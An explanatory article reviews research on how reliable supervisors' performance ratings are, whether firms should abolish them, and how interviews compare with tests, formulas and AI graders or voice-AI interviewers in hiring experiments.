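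| 3 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

Adding a second rater improves reliability more than adding any later one. An ordinary annual review by one rater has a reliability of 0.45, and a second rater makes it about as reliable as a single rating collected for research. Going from five raters to ten improves reliability much less.

The formula treats everything that raters share as signal, including their shared mistakes. Suppose that 35% of the variance in each rating reflects performance, 17% reflects a bias common to all supervisors, such as a preference for people who speak confidently in meetings, and 48% is specific to the individual rater. Two supervisors' ratings would then correlate at 0.52, and a single rating would correlate with actual performance at √0.35, or 0.59. Averaging five ratings would raise the correlation with performance to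 0.75. The reliability of that average would be 0.84, which would imply a correlation of 0.92 if the shared bias were ignored. As more raters were added, the reliability would approach 1, but the correlation with performance could not exceed √(0.35/0.52), or 0.82, because averaging does not reduce the shared bias.

### How much of a rating comes from the rater

Few employees have many supervisors, so employers who want more opinions also ask colleagues, subordinates and sometimes clients. Researchers can use these multisource ratings to estimate how much of a score depends on the employee and how much on the rater.

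*Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings* (Scullen, Mount and Goff, 2000) analyzed two data sets, covering 2,350 and 2,142 managers. Two bosses, two peers and two subordinates rated each manager on three aspects of performance, and the managers also rated themselves. If all seven raters score a manager highly, the likely reason is the manager's performance. If one peer scores the manager higher than everyone else does on all three aspects, the reason is probably that peer's way of rating. By this logic, raters' individual ways of rating accounted for 62% of the variance in ratings in one data set and 53% in the other. The managers' performance accounted for 21% and 25%, and random error for 11% and 18%.

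These numbers are hard to reconcile with the research on pairs of supervisors. If the same shares applied to bosses, two bosses' ratings of the same manager would correlate at about 0.3, far below even the old average of 0.52. The managers in both data sets were receiving feedback for their development, and most of their raters were not their bosses. The data therefore don't show that more than half of a supervisor's rating reflects the supervisor rather than the person being rated.

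Other researchers dispute how to divide the variance in ratings. Scullen and colleagues found that a rater's role, such as boss or peer, made little difference. Hoffman, Lance and colleagues (2010), in *Rater Source Effects Are Alive and Well After All*, fitted a different statistical model to multisource ratings and attributed 22% of the variance to roles, 58% to individual raters and under 4% to general performance. *Rater source factors represent important subcomponents of the criterion construct space* defends the differences between roles as alternative and perhaps equally valid views of the employee. A subordinate, for example, knows things about a manager's temper that a boss may never see.

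Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues (2020), in *The Implications of Unconfounding Multisource Performance Ratings*, argued that all the earlier breakdowns of rating variance had mixed up different causes. Some studies had left out roles and others individual raters. The statistical technique that Scullen and colleagues used can also give misleading results. Their model estimated every effect at once. After they combined the answers to separate questions, individual raters accounted for about 17% of the variance in one sample and 6% in the other. Averaging raters within each role reduced these shares to 9% and 4%. General performance accounted for 27% to 39%, and most of the rest came from roles.

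The new split is not conclusive, because the same team's separate analysis of the supervisors in these samples gave a very different result, with individual raters accounting for about half of the variance or more. Jackson and colleagues say that rater effects become more prominent once a model no longer includes roles. But two supervisors have the same role, so a large role effect should make them agree, and these supervisors agreed poorly. The supervisor-only result is more relevant to an ordinary review by one boss, and it is also closer to the old average of 0.52.

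In both analyses by Jackson and colleagues, raters barely distinguished one quality from another, so most of the scores on a review form with two dozen of them repeat one general impression. The managers were scored on 4 qualities in one sample and 24 in the other, but performance on specific qualities accounted for less than 3% of the variance in the combined scores. Broader groups of qualities accounted for up to 10% in the second sample. The psychologist Edward Thorndike complained in 1920 that raters were "unable to treat an individual as a compound of separate qualities".

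### Self-ratings and measured output

Employees see more of their own work than any supervisor does, and they rate it quite differently from how their supervisors do. *Self-Other Agreement in Job Performance Ratings* (Heidemeier and Moser, 2009) pooled 115 samples with 37,752 people and found an average correlation of 0.22 between self-ratings and supervisors' ratings, or 0.34 after correction. At 0.22, the two sets of ratings would put a pair of employees in the same order only 57% of the time.

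In Western samples, employees also rated themselves higher than their supervisors did, by about a third of a standard deviation. If ratings follow a normal distribution, the average self-rating is higher than 63% of the supervisors' ratings. The gap alone does not prove that the employees are wrong, although they have an interest in a good score. It makes reviews harder to deliver, because many employees will consider even an accurate rating unfair.

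Objective measures, such as counts of output, don't depend on the opinion of the reviewer or the employee. *On the Interchangeability of Objective and Subjective Measures of Employee Performance* (Bommer, Johnson and colleagues, 1995) combined studies that had both ratings and objective measures for the same people. The average corrected correlation was 0.39, too low for either kind of measure to replace the other. The correlation was higher when both measured the same aspect of the work.

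Output is also an imperfect measure of performance, so a correlation of 0.39 does not show that ratings miss most of what matters. A salesperson with a rich territory can outsell a better colleague, and sales figures leave out the hours someone spends training a newcomer. A good supervisor allows for both, which makes the rating more accurate but lowers its correlation with output. Rewarding flattery also lowers the correlation, so the correlation alone cannot show whether supervisors are correcting for flaws in the output data or adding bias.

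### What a strong record predicts about promotion

Employers also use past performance to forecast how someone will do in a different job. Benson, Li and Shue (2019), in *Promotions and the Peter Principle*, tested such forecasts using records of 38,843 sales workers at 131 American firms, 1,553 of whom became managers between 2005 and 2011. The Peter principle is the idea that firms promote people for excelling at their current job even when others would make better managers.

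In a column on the study published by the World Economic Forum (2019), the economists reported that a worker who sold twice as much as a colleague was about 15% more likely to be promoted. They also measured how much each new manager contributed to their subordinates' sales, adjusting for who the subordinates were and for conditions at the firm that month. Among promoted workers, those who had sold twice as much before promotion contributed 7.5% less as managers.

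That comparison alone does not show that good sellers make bad managers. Weak sellers who win promotion probably have some other strength, such as skill at organising a team, so they are a select group. Benson and colleagues therefore looked at borderline promotions, which happened only because a firm was promoting unusually many people that month. If firms held everyone to the same standard of managerial promise, borderline strong sellers should manage as well as borderline weak ones. The borderline strong sellers managed worse, which suggests that firms accept less managerial promise from their best sellers. The economists estimate that choosing people purely for their expected quality as managers would raise the average quality of new managers by 30%.

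Sales are a fairly reliable measure, so unreliable ratings cannot explain this result. Even an accurate measure of someone's present work can be a poor predictor when the next job needs other skills. Firms may also have good reasons to base promotions on sales, because the hope of promotion motivates the rest of the sales force. Firms whose managers led larger teams gave less weight to sales and more to how often a worker had shared credit with colleagues, which did predict success as a manager.

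Many large employers ask supervisors to rate each employee's current performance and also their "potential", which is a forecast. *"Potential" and the Gender Promotion Gap* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2022) studied 29,809 management-track employees of a North American retail chain, where supervisors scored both from 1 to 3. Women were 7.4% more likely than men to get the top score for performance but 28% less likely to get it for potential. They were also 13% less likely to be promoted, and the difference in potential scores accounted for up to half of the promotion gap.

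The forecasts consistently underestimated women. Women received higher performance ratings the following year than men who had started with the same scores for performance and potential, both among those who stayed in their job and among those who were promoted. They were also less likely to leave the company. Their supervisors still gave them lower potential scores again the next year. Men were more likely to quit when they were passed over for promotion, and Benson and colleagues found signs that supervisors raised the scores of people they feared losing, which would mean that they used the scores partly to retain staff.

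The measure of later performance was mostly a supervisor's rating, so the test relies on the kind of rating whose faults it is meant to detect. Benson and colleagues had sales figures for some of the employees, and women outperformed men on those too. The potential scores were still useful, since a simulation that ignored these scores chose people for promotion who performed worse on average. Raising the potential scores of women with top performance ratings removed the promotion gap and improved expected performance.

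### The debate on abolishing ratings

By one count, at least 51 large companies were dropping performance ratings by September 2015. *Getting Rid of Performance Ratings* (Adler, Campion and colleagues, 2016) presents a debate held at SIOP that year on whether others should follow. Nobody in the debate defended the usual practice. Surveys quoted there found that over 90% of managers, employees and heads of HR thought their system did not deliver what they expected. A manager spent about 210 hours a year on the system, and it could cost a company of 10,000 people more than $35 million.

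Alan Colquitt of Eli Lilly, Kevin Murphy, co-author of the 2000 critique of interrater correlations, and Rob Ollander-Krane of Gap argued for abolishing performance ratings. Decades of work on better rating scales had achieved so little that two leading researchers called for a halt to it in 1980, and training raters had helped only slightly. The three blamed poor ratings more on supervisors' motives than on their ability. High scores please staff, bring them rewards and make the supervisor's own team look good. Few organisations reward accuracy or punish inflation, and a better form does not change these incentives. Yet 89% of companies link pay to these scores.

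Michael Campion of Purdue University, Seymour Adler of the consultancy Aon Hewitt and Amy Grubb of the FBI defended ratings. They replied that managers judge their staff whether or not they write down a number. Many companies that announced the end of ratings still had managers enter a recommended pay rise for each person, which is still a rating. Others had only shortened the form or stopped forcing scores into a fixed distribution. Without any score, a company would have to base pay and promotion on written comments, which are harder to compare, or on seniority. The three wanted to improve ratings by using more raters and calibration, in which managers meet to justify their proposed scores to one another.

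The two sides were partly answering different questions. The abolitionists had strong evidence that ratings measure performance badly. They put off explaining how a company could reward individuals without ratings, and conceded that companies which drop individual ratings cannot keep rewards based on individual performance. The defenders made a good argument that employees would still be judged without ratings, but had little evidence that recording a score improves those judgements. An employer who stops recording scores also loses the means of checking the judgements. Benson and colleagues could detect the bias against women at the retail chain only because supervisors had written their forecasts down.

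The abolitionists cited agreement between raters in the 0.50s, but newer estimates for supervisors are around 0.65, which weakens that argument. Another of their arguments is now stronger, because later research found that separate scores for separate qualities add very little. That finding favours a much shorter form. The retail study partly supports both sides, because the potential scores were biased but useful. All of these studies examine organisations that kept their ratings, so they cannot show whether pay and promotion decisions get better or worse when a company drops ratings.

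### What weak ratings mean for interview research

If supervisors' errors were purely random, the dispute over reliability would matter little for interviews. The validities of 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones assume a reliability of 0.60. With the old figure of 0.52, they would rise to about 0.45 and 0.20. With 0.69, the highest estimate by Jackson and colleagues, they would fall to about 0.39 and 0.18. In both cases, structured interviews would still be more than twice as valid as unstructured ones.

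Biases that supervisors share could matter much more. In the imaginary ratings described earlier, 35% of the variance is performance and 17% is a shared liking for confident speakers. If interview scores correlate with these ratings at 0.30, the standard correction, using a reliability of 0.52, gives a validity of 0.42. This is too low if interview scores are unrelated to the bias, because the entire 0.30 then comes from real performance and the true correlation with performance is 0.30/√0.35, or 0.51.

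But interviewers may like confident speakers too. Suppose interview scores correlate at 0.40 with the shared bias, and that the bias is unrelated to performance. The bias then contributes 0.40 × √0.17, or about 0.16, to the observed correlation. That leaves less than 0.14 for performance, so the true validity is only 0.23. The same data and the same corrected figure of 0.42 could therefore come from an interview that predicts performance well or from one that mostly predicts whom the boss will like.

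Structured interviews may suffer less from this problem, because fixed questions about the job leave less room for charm. Their advantage over unstructured interviews would then be larger than in the published figures. But an employer who plans interviews around a list of valued qualities may also have supervisors rate by that list, and any mistake in it would then raise the correlation between interview scores and ratings. Averaging the ratings of more supervisors would not show which of these is happening, because it would not remove the preferences they share. Researchers would need outcomes that no supervisor judged, such as output or time in the job, though each covers only part of the work.

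## What happened when interviewers were overruled or replaced

Studies that follow only the people selected cannot show how rejected applicants would have done. *Validity Of Admissions Measures in Predicting Performance Outcomes*, by Kulatunga-Moruzi and Norman, points out this limitation in research on medical schools. Better evidence comes from the rare cases in which rejected applicants were admitted anyway, and from experiments that took part of the decision away from the people who usually make it.

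### Rejected applicants who got in anyway

In 1979, a new law forced the University of Texas Medical School at Houston to take 50 more students late in the admissions season. The school had already rejected these applicants, largely on impressions from unstructured interviews. DeVaul and colleagues (1987) compared them with the classmates the school had initially accepted. *Belief in the unstructured interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2013) reports that the two groups did not differ meaningfully in drop-out rates, academic performance, clinical performance or honours by the end of medical school and one year of postgraduate training.

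With only 50 students in one group, a real difference could have gone undetected. Suppose the comparison group had 150 students and both groups had the same average results. The margin of error would be 1.96 × √(1/50 + 1/150), or 0.32 standard deviations, so the initially rejected students could have been up to that much worse. If 10% of each group dropped out, the true drop-out rates could differ by almost ten percentage points.

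How much this uncertainty matters depends on the difference a useful interview would have produced. The expected gap in performance is the interview's validity multiplied by the gap in interview scores. If the accepted students had scored 1.5 standard deviations higher in interviews with a validity of 0.42, the average for structured interviews, the expected performance gap would be 0.63 standard deviations, which a study of this size would almost certainly detect. With a validity of 0.19, the average for unstructured interviews, the expected gap would be only 0.29, which the study would probably miss. If the students had scored 2.5 standard deviations higher, even a validity of 0.19 would give an expected gap of 0.48, which the study would usually detect. The Houston result is therefore good evidence that the interviews did not predict performance well, but weaker evidence that they did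 not predict it at all.

The outcomes also do not fully measure job performance. Grades and honours measure performance in training, and clinical marks depend heavily on supervising doctors' judgement, so those marks share some of the faults of performance ratings.

Milstein and colleagues (1981) studied applicants whom Yale's medical school had interviewed and who then trained elsewhere. Some had turned down an offer from Yale, and Yale had rejected the others. The two groups did about equally well in medical school. However, the comparison included only rejected applicants whom another school had admitted, so the weakest were probably missing. The Houston study avoids this problem because the school had to admit students it had previously rejected.

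### Judgement against a formula

An interviewer may learn something useful and then combine it badly with the other evidence about a candidate. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled studies that compared experts with a formula, using the same information, such as test scores and interview ratings. The experts weighed the evidence in their heads, while the formula used fixed weights. The experts' judgements correlated at 0.28 with job performance, and the formula's predictions at 0.44. Given two random candidates, the experts would pick the better performer 59% of the time and the formula 64%.

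The experts lost accuracy even when they knew the job and the organisation well. The outcome was again measured mostly by supervisors' ratings. Flaws in those ratings would not easily explain the gap, because human judges seem more likely than a formula to share a supervisor's preferences. The result counts against letting interviewers decide how much an interview score should matter in each case, but not against holding interviews, since the score can be one of the formula's inputs.

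Dana and colleagues trace the debate over expert and statistical prediction to a 1954 book by the psychologist Paul Meehl, and report that statistical predictions have nearly always equalled or beaten expert ones since. The usual defence of judgement is that a formula overlooks unusual facts. Meehl's example was a broken leg, which would ruin a formula's prediction that someone will go to the cinema tonight. He replied that if experts were good at spotting such facts, they would be more accurate than formulas overall, and they are not. Dana and colleagues point out that he was treating all mistakes as equally serious. An interviewer who makes many small errors might still be worth having if she reliably catches the one candidate who would do serious harm. They doubt that interviewers can do this without also raising many false alarms.

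Managers who overrule a hiring test assume they know a decisive fact about the applicant that the test missed. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied such decisions at 15 firms that employed low-skilled service workers and had introduced a job test. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, from most to least promising, but managers could still hire whom they liked. The paper counted a hire as an exception when a manager chose a yellow applicant although a green one was available. After the firms introduced the test, new hires stayed in the job about 15% longer on average.

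Given similar applicants, managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. If managers had made exceptions because they knew something the test didn't measure, those who made more of them should have ended up with better staff. Green applicants whom a manager passed over and hired later also tended to stay longer than the yellow applicants hired ahead of them. The main outcome was retention, which matters a great deal to firms with high turnover but doesn't measure how well people work. Where the economists had data on output, they found no sign that exceptions brought in more productive workers to make up for the shorter stays.

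### Replacing the people who grade applications

*Finding Talent in the Age of AI* (Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2025) reports a field experiment in Ghana that compared human judgement, automated judgement and a mixture of the two. The researchers worked with a non-profit that places recent graduates in poor rural schools for two years. Applicants write six short essays, which evaluators grade from 1 to 5 against written criteria. Anyone with a total of at least 18 can attend an assessment day, where different evaluators score a problem-solving exercise, a group activity, a mock lesson and an interview. Applicants who average at least 50 out of 100 receive an offer.

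In the 2023 recruitment round, the economists randomly assigned 697 applications to three groups. In one group, only the evaluators' grades counted. In another, evaluators entered a grade, saw the grade suggested by OpenAI's language model GPT-4, and could then revise their own. In the third, only GPT-4's grades counted. The model had the organisation's criteria but no graded examples. Neither the applicants nor the assessors on the day knew which group an applicant had been in. The table gives estimates adjusted for differences between the applications.

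| Share of all applicants who | Evaluators alone | Evaluators shown the AI's grade | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| passed the essay stage | 59.3% | 65.3% | 88.8% |
| attended the assessment day | 28.4% | 33.4% | 46.8% |
| received an offer | 20.6% | 25.5% | 38.0% |
| accepted it | 14.9% | 16.8% | 25.8% |

Much of the AI's advantage came from leniency. GPT-4 graded 56% of answers higher than the evaluators did and 8% lower, so it let about 50% more people through to the assessment day. If the extra people had been as good as the rest, the offer rate would have risen in proportion, from 20.6% to about 31%. The organisation could have achieved some of this gain by lowering its pass mark.

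Leniency doesn't explain the remaining rise to 38%. To remove its effect, Awuah and colleagues compared only the applicants with the highest essay grades in each group. Among roughly the top 50, 32% received an offer when evaluators had graded alone and 49% when the AI had graded alone. Among the top 10, with ties included, the figures were 33% and 71%. The human grades seem to have been almost uninformative at the top of the scale. About 35% of the other applicants who passed the evaluators' grading received an offer, so those in the evaluators' top 10 were no more likely to receive one.

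Giving evaluators the AI's grade changed little because they seldom adopted it. When their initial grade differed from the AI's, their final grade still differed in 81% of cases. They were much more willing to lower a grade than to raise one, revising 62% of grades that were above the AI's but only 23% of those below it. Grading with the AI's help also took 13% to 17% longer. About 60% of applicants had used a language model for at least one essay. Evaluators were more likely to reject the AI's advice on those essays, although the criteria did not cover how an essay was written.

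The experiment is less clear about whether evaluators wasted the AI's help. Across all applicants, the AI alone did significantly better than evaluators who saw its grades. Among only the top-ranked applicants, the difference was not statistically significant. The groups were small, so the experiment may have missed an improvement in the evaluators' choice of top candidates when they had the AI's help.

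The evaluators' task was hard, and two of them working separately gave the same grade to only 44% of answers. When GPT-4 graded an answer again, it gave the same grade about 80% of the time. That consistency alone would give the AI an advantage, as it does for a formula.

This experiment measured whether applicants were hired, and nobody has yet reported how well the new fellows taught. An offer depended on a day of exercises that included an interview and a mock lesson, which is a work sample. The AI was therefore partly predicting how other people would judge the applicant in conversation.

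### Replacing the interviewer

The largest experiment, reported in *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), replaced human interviewers with an AI voice agent but left hiring decisions to humans. It took place at PSG Global Solutions, a firm that recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. Between March and June 2025, the firm received 70,884 applications, of which 67,056 were eligible. Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned 40,103 of these applicants to an AI interview and 13,557 to an interview with a human recruiter. The other eligible applicants could choose, and 78% of them chose the AI.

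Both kinds of interviewer used the same guide, which lists up to 14 topics and allows follow-up questions. Applicants also took a language and reasoning test. A recruiter then reviewed the interview and the test results and decided whether to make an offer. The study compares two ways of conducting a fairly structured interview, so it does not show how an AI would compare with an interviewer who asks whatever comes to mind.

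| Outcome | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed a month after starting | 4.62% | 5.42% |
| Still employed after a month, as a share of those who started | 82.0% | 81.9% |

The first three rows are shares of all applicants, and the AI group did significantly better in each. The final row, calculated from the numbers of people in the other rows, shows that the AI's advantage arose before anyone began work. More applicants received offers and more of them turned up, but those who started were no more likely to stay. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports a 6% retention advantage among people who accepted an offer and started the job, but in the paper that figure covers everyone who accepted, including those who never started.

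The reason the AI group received more offers is harder to establish. The voice agent covered an average of 6.8 topics per interview, compared with 5.5 for recruiters. It reached at least ten topics in half its interviews, while recruiters did so in a quarter of theirs. Recruiters more often ended an interview early because an applicant failed some requirement, such as living close enough to the office. But applicants refused to continue talking to a machine in 5% of the AI's interviews, and the system failed in 7%.

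The experiment also differed in that recruiters who conducted interviews scored their own, while recruiters in the AI group scored interviews they had taken no part in. Recruiters gave applicants interviewed by the AI higher interview scores, but relied less on those scores and more on the language test. Some of the improvement could therefore come from having someone other than the interviewer score the interview, which a firm could also do by having recruiters score each other's interviews.

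Speed is another possible explanation. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Can an AI Interview You Better Than a Human?*, point out that the AI could interview applicants immediately, whereas a recruiter needed an appointment. Applicants in this market often apply to several recruitment firms, so a quick interview might keep some who would otherwise take another job. Benzell and Fradkin also note that offer decisions took longer after AI interviews, which would have the opposite effect.

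Jabarian and Henkel also asked the firm's recruiters to predict the results. Studies of hiring usually don't record such beliefs. Of the 173 recruiters who replied, 61% expected the AI's interviews to be of lower quality. The table shows their other predictions for applicants interviewed by the AI.

| Recruiters' forecast | Worse than with human interviewers | Equal | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an offer | 36% | 49% | 15% |
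| Retention | 48% | 39% | 13% |

Few recruiters predicted the direction of the results, although those who expected equal retention were right about people who had started work. The survey took place after the experiment, and 133 of the 173 recruiters had already evaluated AI interviews, so unfamiliarity can't fully explain their pessimism. They may have overrated their own interviewing, underrated the AI or disliked the idea of being replaced. They gave a direction but no probability, so we can't tell from their answers how well calibrated they were.

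After discussing the evidence, Benzell raised his stated confidence that AI interviewing works for call centres from 40% to 90%, and Fradkin raised his from 20% to 75%. For job interviews in general, Fradkin went only from 1% to 5%. Call-centre work has unusually high turnover and an unusually standard hiring process, and Jabarian himself told Chicago Booth that voice AI probably suits high-volume, structured roles best.

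A month is also a short time to judge a hire. The 2025 paper had only indirect evidence on the quality of people's work. The firm had dismissed about 41% of those who left in each group, mainly for absence or failed performance checks. The revised version, Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* (2026), reports that the productivity of hired workers did not decline. According to a review of AI recruitment systems, *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), only some of the hires had performance records, and the three performance measures covered different sets of workers and months. The data showed no significant or economically meaningful differences. The experiment therefore supports a claim about filling jobs more strongly than one about finding better workers.

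Jabarian took an unpaid post as chief AI economist at PSG in August 2025, after the study was complete. The economists had registered their plan in advance, and the firm had no role in the analysis.

### Replacing the person who scores the interview

*A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Monash University, compared human and AI scores for the same interviews. The researchers advertised three kinds of technology job in the United States and asked most applicants to record answers to five set questions. Professional recruiters and a widely used commercial AI tool separately scored 1,019 interviews on the same scale. The recruiters watched or listened to the recordings, while the AI had only transcripts.

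About a year later, the economists looked up the applicants on LinkedIn. Around 44% of those they found had a new job or role. Applicants with an AI score one standard deviation higher were 7.2 percentage points more likely to have one, compared with 3.9 points for the recruiters' scores. Both predictions were weak. The AI's scores explained 2.0% of the variation in who had a new job or role (a correlation of about 0.14), and the recruiters' scores explained 0.6% (about 0.08). An automated score of the applicants' CVs explained 0.7%, about as much as the recruiters' scores, though it was tested on a larger group that included people who had not completed an interview.

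Avery and colleagues conclude that the AI predicted success substantially better than the recruiters did, but their evidence is mixed. When they used both scores together to predict whether applicants got a new job or role, almost all the predictive power came from the AI's score, although the difference between the two scores was significant only at the 10% level. The same was true for whether unemployed applicants found work. The difference was clearest for who held a senior post a year later. However, they had not preregistered that outcome, and many applicants may already have been senior when they were interviewed.

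All three outcomes also depend on other employers' hiring decisions, which usually involve interviews. A candidate who speaks fluently about past achievements may score well with the AI and later impress a hiring manager, without being any better at the work. The AI's score could predict success in interviews rather than success in a job. Some people may also have changed jobs because they were dismissed, and this measure would count them as successes if they had found another job.

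The recruiters' scores had a weakness that did not depend on LinkedIn. Their scores for an applicant's first answer correlated above 0.80 with those for each later answer, compared with 0.49 to 0.56 for the AI. Adding the recruiters' scores for later questions hardly improved their prediction of who would find a new job, whereas each added question improved the AI's prediction. The recruiters seem to have formed an impression from the first answer and kept it, much as supervisors rate two dozen qualities on a review form from one general impression.

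The AI's developers trained it to score interviews using more than 125,000 interviews, each rated by two or three human experts. A model trained this way can outperform individual experts because each expert's quirks largely average out, but it will also learn any preference they share.

The people scored were also an unusual group, because only 40% of those invited to a recorded interview completed it. In a control group, 85% clicked a link, which was all they had to do to remain under consideration. Many of the best-qualified applicants dropped out at the recorded interview, so an employer who adopted the system for its more accurate scores could end up choosing from a worse pool.

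### Google's interview scores

Companies hold far more data on interviews than most researchers do, and the best-known corporate finding comes from Google. The Daily Beast's *Even Google Doesn't Do Interviews Better* quotes the company as saying it compared tens of thousands of interview scores with later job performance and found "zero relationship". The quote comes from Laszlo Bock, then Google's head of personnel, in a 2013 *New York Times* interview. Bock was in a position to know, but his remark is first-hand testimony, not a published study. He gave no correlation and did not explain how Google had measured performance.

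His claim was also narrower than many retellings suggest. Google wanted to know whether any of its interviewers were especially good at picking people. He reported only one who was, a leading expert who interviewed only candidates in his own speciality. Expertise may well explain the expert's record, but luck can produce similar ones. If 1,000 interviewers had no skill and Google could check each against 20 hires, about 25 would show a correlation above 0.44 by chance.

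Google could compare scores with performance only for people it had hired, which creates a problem beyond the narrowing of scores described earlier. Someone who was hired despite interviewing badly probably had another strength, such as excellent past work. Among the people hired, low interview scores therefore go with other strengths, which makes the interview look less predictive than it is. Suppose interview scores and a separate assessment of past work each correlate at 0.40 with performance and are unrelated to each other. If a firm adds the two scores and hires the top 10% of applicants, the correlation between interview scores and performance among its staff falls to about 0.10. Errors in the performance measure would lower it further, and a company might reasonably describe the result as no relationship.

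Because the correlation among staff was near zero, a manager at Google could have learned almost nothing about which of two colleagues was the better engineer from their old interview scores. But the correlation can't show that the company would have done as well by hiring the people it turned away.

Bock also said that structured interviews with a consistent scoring guide worked well, while brainteasers predicted nothing. If Google found that structured interviews predicted performance among its own staff, the failure of its other interviews is stronger evidence against them, because hiring only selected applicants would have weakened both correlations. He gave no figures for that comparison either. To measure directly how much its interviews contributed, Google would have had to hire some applicants regardless of their scores, as the Houston medical school was forced to do with its students.

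## Experiments on interviewers' confidence

To measure overconfidence, researchers need to know what people believed, which validity studies don't record. Surveys of practitioners provide some of this information, as do experiments in which people make predictions that researchers can check.

### What practitioners say about interviews

In a survey Terpstra published in 1996, 201 human resources executives rated the unstructured interview as more effective than any written test of ability, aptitude or personality. Highhouse (2008) compared their opinions with validity figures for sales jobs in *Stubborn Reliance on Intuition and Subjectivity in Employee Selection*, and each of the tests had higher validity than the interview. Sackett and colleagues' newer validity estimates are also higher for ability tests (0.31) than for unstructured interviews (0.19).

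Ignorance of the research doesn't fully explain these opinions. One of Highhouse's students surveyed 206 human resources professionals, who agreed by more than three to one that tests are an effective way to evaluate candidates. By similar margins, they agreed that an informal discussion reveals more, and that they could "read between the lines" to tell whether someone was suitable. Highhouse compares them to people who know that a store-brand cold remedy has the same ingredients as the famous brand, but still buy the famous brand when they have a cold.

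Lievens, Highhouse and De Corte found a similar attachment to interviews in an experiment where retail managers judged hypothetical applicants. When an interview had assessed extraversion and a written test had assessed mental ability, the managers gave extraversion more weight. When the researchers swapped the methods, mental ability counted for more. The managers seem to have cared more about whether someone had judged a quality face to face than about which quality it was.

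Highhouse traces the preference partly to a belief that near-perfect prediction is possible. He quotes a psychologist who proudly told a client that a mechanical comprehension test had a validity of 0.50. A senior official replied, "I fail to see the basis for your enthusiasm." A test with that validity would pick the better of two randomly chosen candidates 67% of the time, which is good by the standards of the field. It is easier to be optimistic about an interviewer, whose judgement, unlike a test, usually has no published error rate.

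These surveys are old, and they mostly record a preference for a method, which is different from overconfidence in it. A manager may want to meet candidates to win them over, or because choosing staff from a list of scores would look careless. Even a high rating for effectiveness is hard to interpret. An executive who rates interviews 4 out of 5 might believe they identify the better candidate 90% of the time or 60%, and only the first belief is clearly too high.

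### Interviews with random answers

Dana and colleagues tested whether an interview can feel informative when the answers contain no information. In their first study, 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University each interviewed another student for 20 minutes, with a break halfway to think of more questions. The interviewers then predicted the student's grade point average (GPA) for one semester, knowing the student's age, subject, year, courses and earlier GPA. The researchers had told them that earlier GPA was the best single statistical predictor. Afterwards, 68 of the interviewers predicted a second student's GPA from the same kinds of background information, without an interview.

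The researchers randomly assigned the interviewers to three groups. One group could ask anything. The other two could ask only closed questions, answerable with yes or no or by choosing between two options. In one of these two groups, the interviewee always answered truthfully. In the other, the interviewee answered truthfully until the break and then secretly switched to a rule based on the first letters of the last two words of the question. The answer was yes if both letters came from the same half of the alphabet (A to M or N to Z) and no otherwise.

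Under this rule, "Do you study every day?" gets a yes (E and D), but "Are you a hard worker?" gets a no (H and W). An interviewer who heard both answers might decide that the student was modest, or put in long hours without much effort. The rule also keeps the answers fairly balanced. If a share p of the relevant words begin with A to M, and the two words are independent, the chance of a yes is

p² + (1 − p)² = 1/2 + 2(p − 1/2)²

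Even if 70% of the words begin with those letters, only 58% of the answers are yes. The same wording always gets the same answer, so the answers aren't strictly random, but they have nothing to do with the student.

Some interviewees worried that their answers would give them away, but none did, and the interviews went much like the others. The table shows the accuracy of each group's predictions. It also shows how strongly the interviewers agreed, on a scale from 1 to 4, that they could infer a lot about the person and that the interview had given them valuable information.

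| Type of interview | Correlation of predicted with actual GPA | Could infer a lot | Got valuable information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any questions | 0.29 | 2.80 | 3.12 |
| Closed questions, true answers | 0.20 | 2.72 | 3.00 |
| Closed questions, random answers after the break | 0.42 | 2.85 | 3.31 |

The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, so the random answers did not help. But interviewers who received them felt just as well informed as the others. Dana and colleagues attribute this to sensemaking, in which people form a coherent impression from whatever they hear. In a real example they give, a woman arrived for a job interview believing she was five minutes early, while the panel thought she was 25 minutes late. She got the job, and one interviewer later praised her composure. The panel could also have taken her calm for arrogance or carelessness, and nobody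 had asked a question that would have tested any of these interpretations.

The interviews also made the predictions worse. Across all three groups, predicted and actual GPA correlated at 0.31 for students the participants had interviewed and at 0.61 for students they had not. Earlier GPA alone correlated with the outcome at 0.65, so participants would have done better to use the earlier GPA they were given as their prediction. For each extra grade point that students earned, the predictions rose by 0.51 points without an interview and by only 0.23 with one.

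Dana and colleagues attribute the loss to dilution, in which uninformative details weaken the influence of good evidence. Their figures allow a rough check. The predictions made after interviews correlated at about 0.58 with earlier GPA, which correlated at 0.65 with the outcome. If everything else in the predictions had been noise, they would have correlated with the outcome at 0.58 × 0.65, or about 0.38. The actual correlation was 0.31, so whatever the interviewers added to the earlier GPA seems to have been no better than noise.

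Highhouse reports a similar result from 1943. Sarbin found that school rank and an aptitude test together predicted students' success at the University of Minnesota with a correlation of 0.45. When counsellors added their own judgement to the same information, the correlation fell to 0.35.

### Watching an interview, and choosing one

Interviewers choose the questions, which might make them more attached to their theories about the candidate. So in the second study by Dana and colleagues, 64 students watched a recorded interview instead of conducting one. Half saw a recording in which every answer followed the letter rule.

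This time the interviews did not reduce accuracy. Predictions correlated with actual GPA at 0.28 with an interview and 0.26 without one. The gap was smaller than in the first study because predictions without an interview were much worse, not because the interviews were more useful. Earlier GPA predicted these interviewees' grades less well, with a correlation of only 0.37, so there was less useful information for the interviews to dilute. Watching an interview may also distract people less than asking the questions, but the studies differed in both respects and can't separate the two explanations.

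The viewers rated random and truthful interviews as almost equally useful. The researchers then told them that half of the recordings contained random answers and asked which kind they had seen. Of the 32 who had watched a truthful interview, 29 said so, but 19 of the 32 who had watched a random one also called it truthful. People could tell the difference to some extent once the researchers had warned them to look for it, but interviewers seldom get such a warning.

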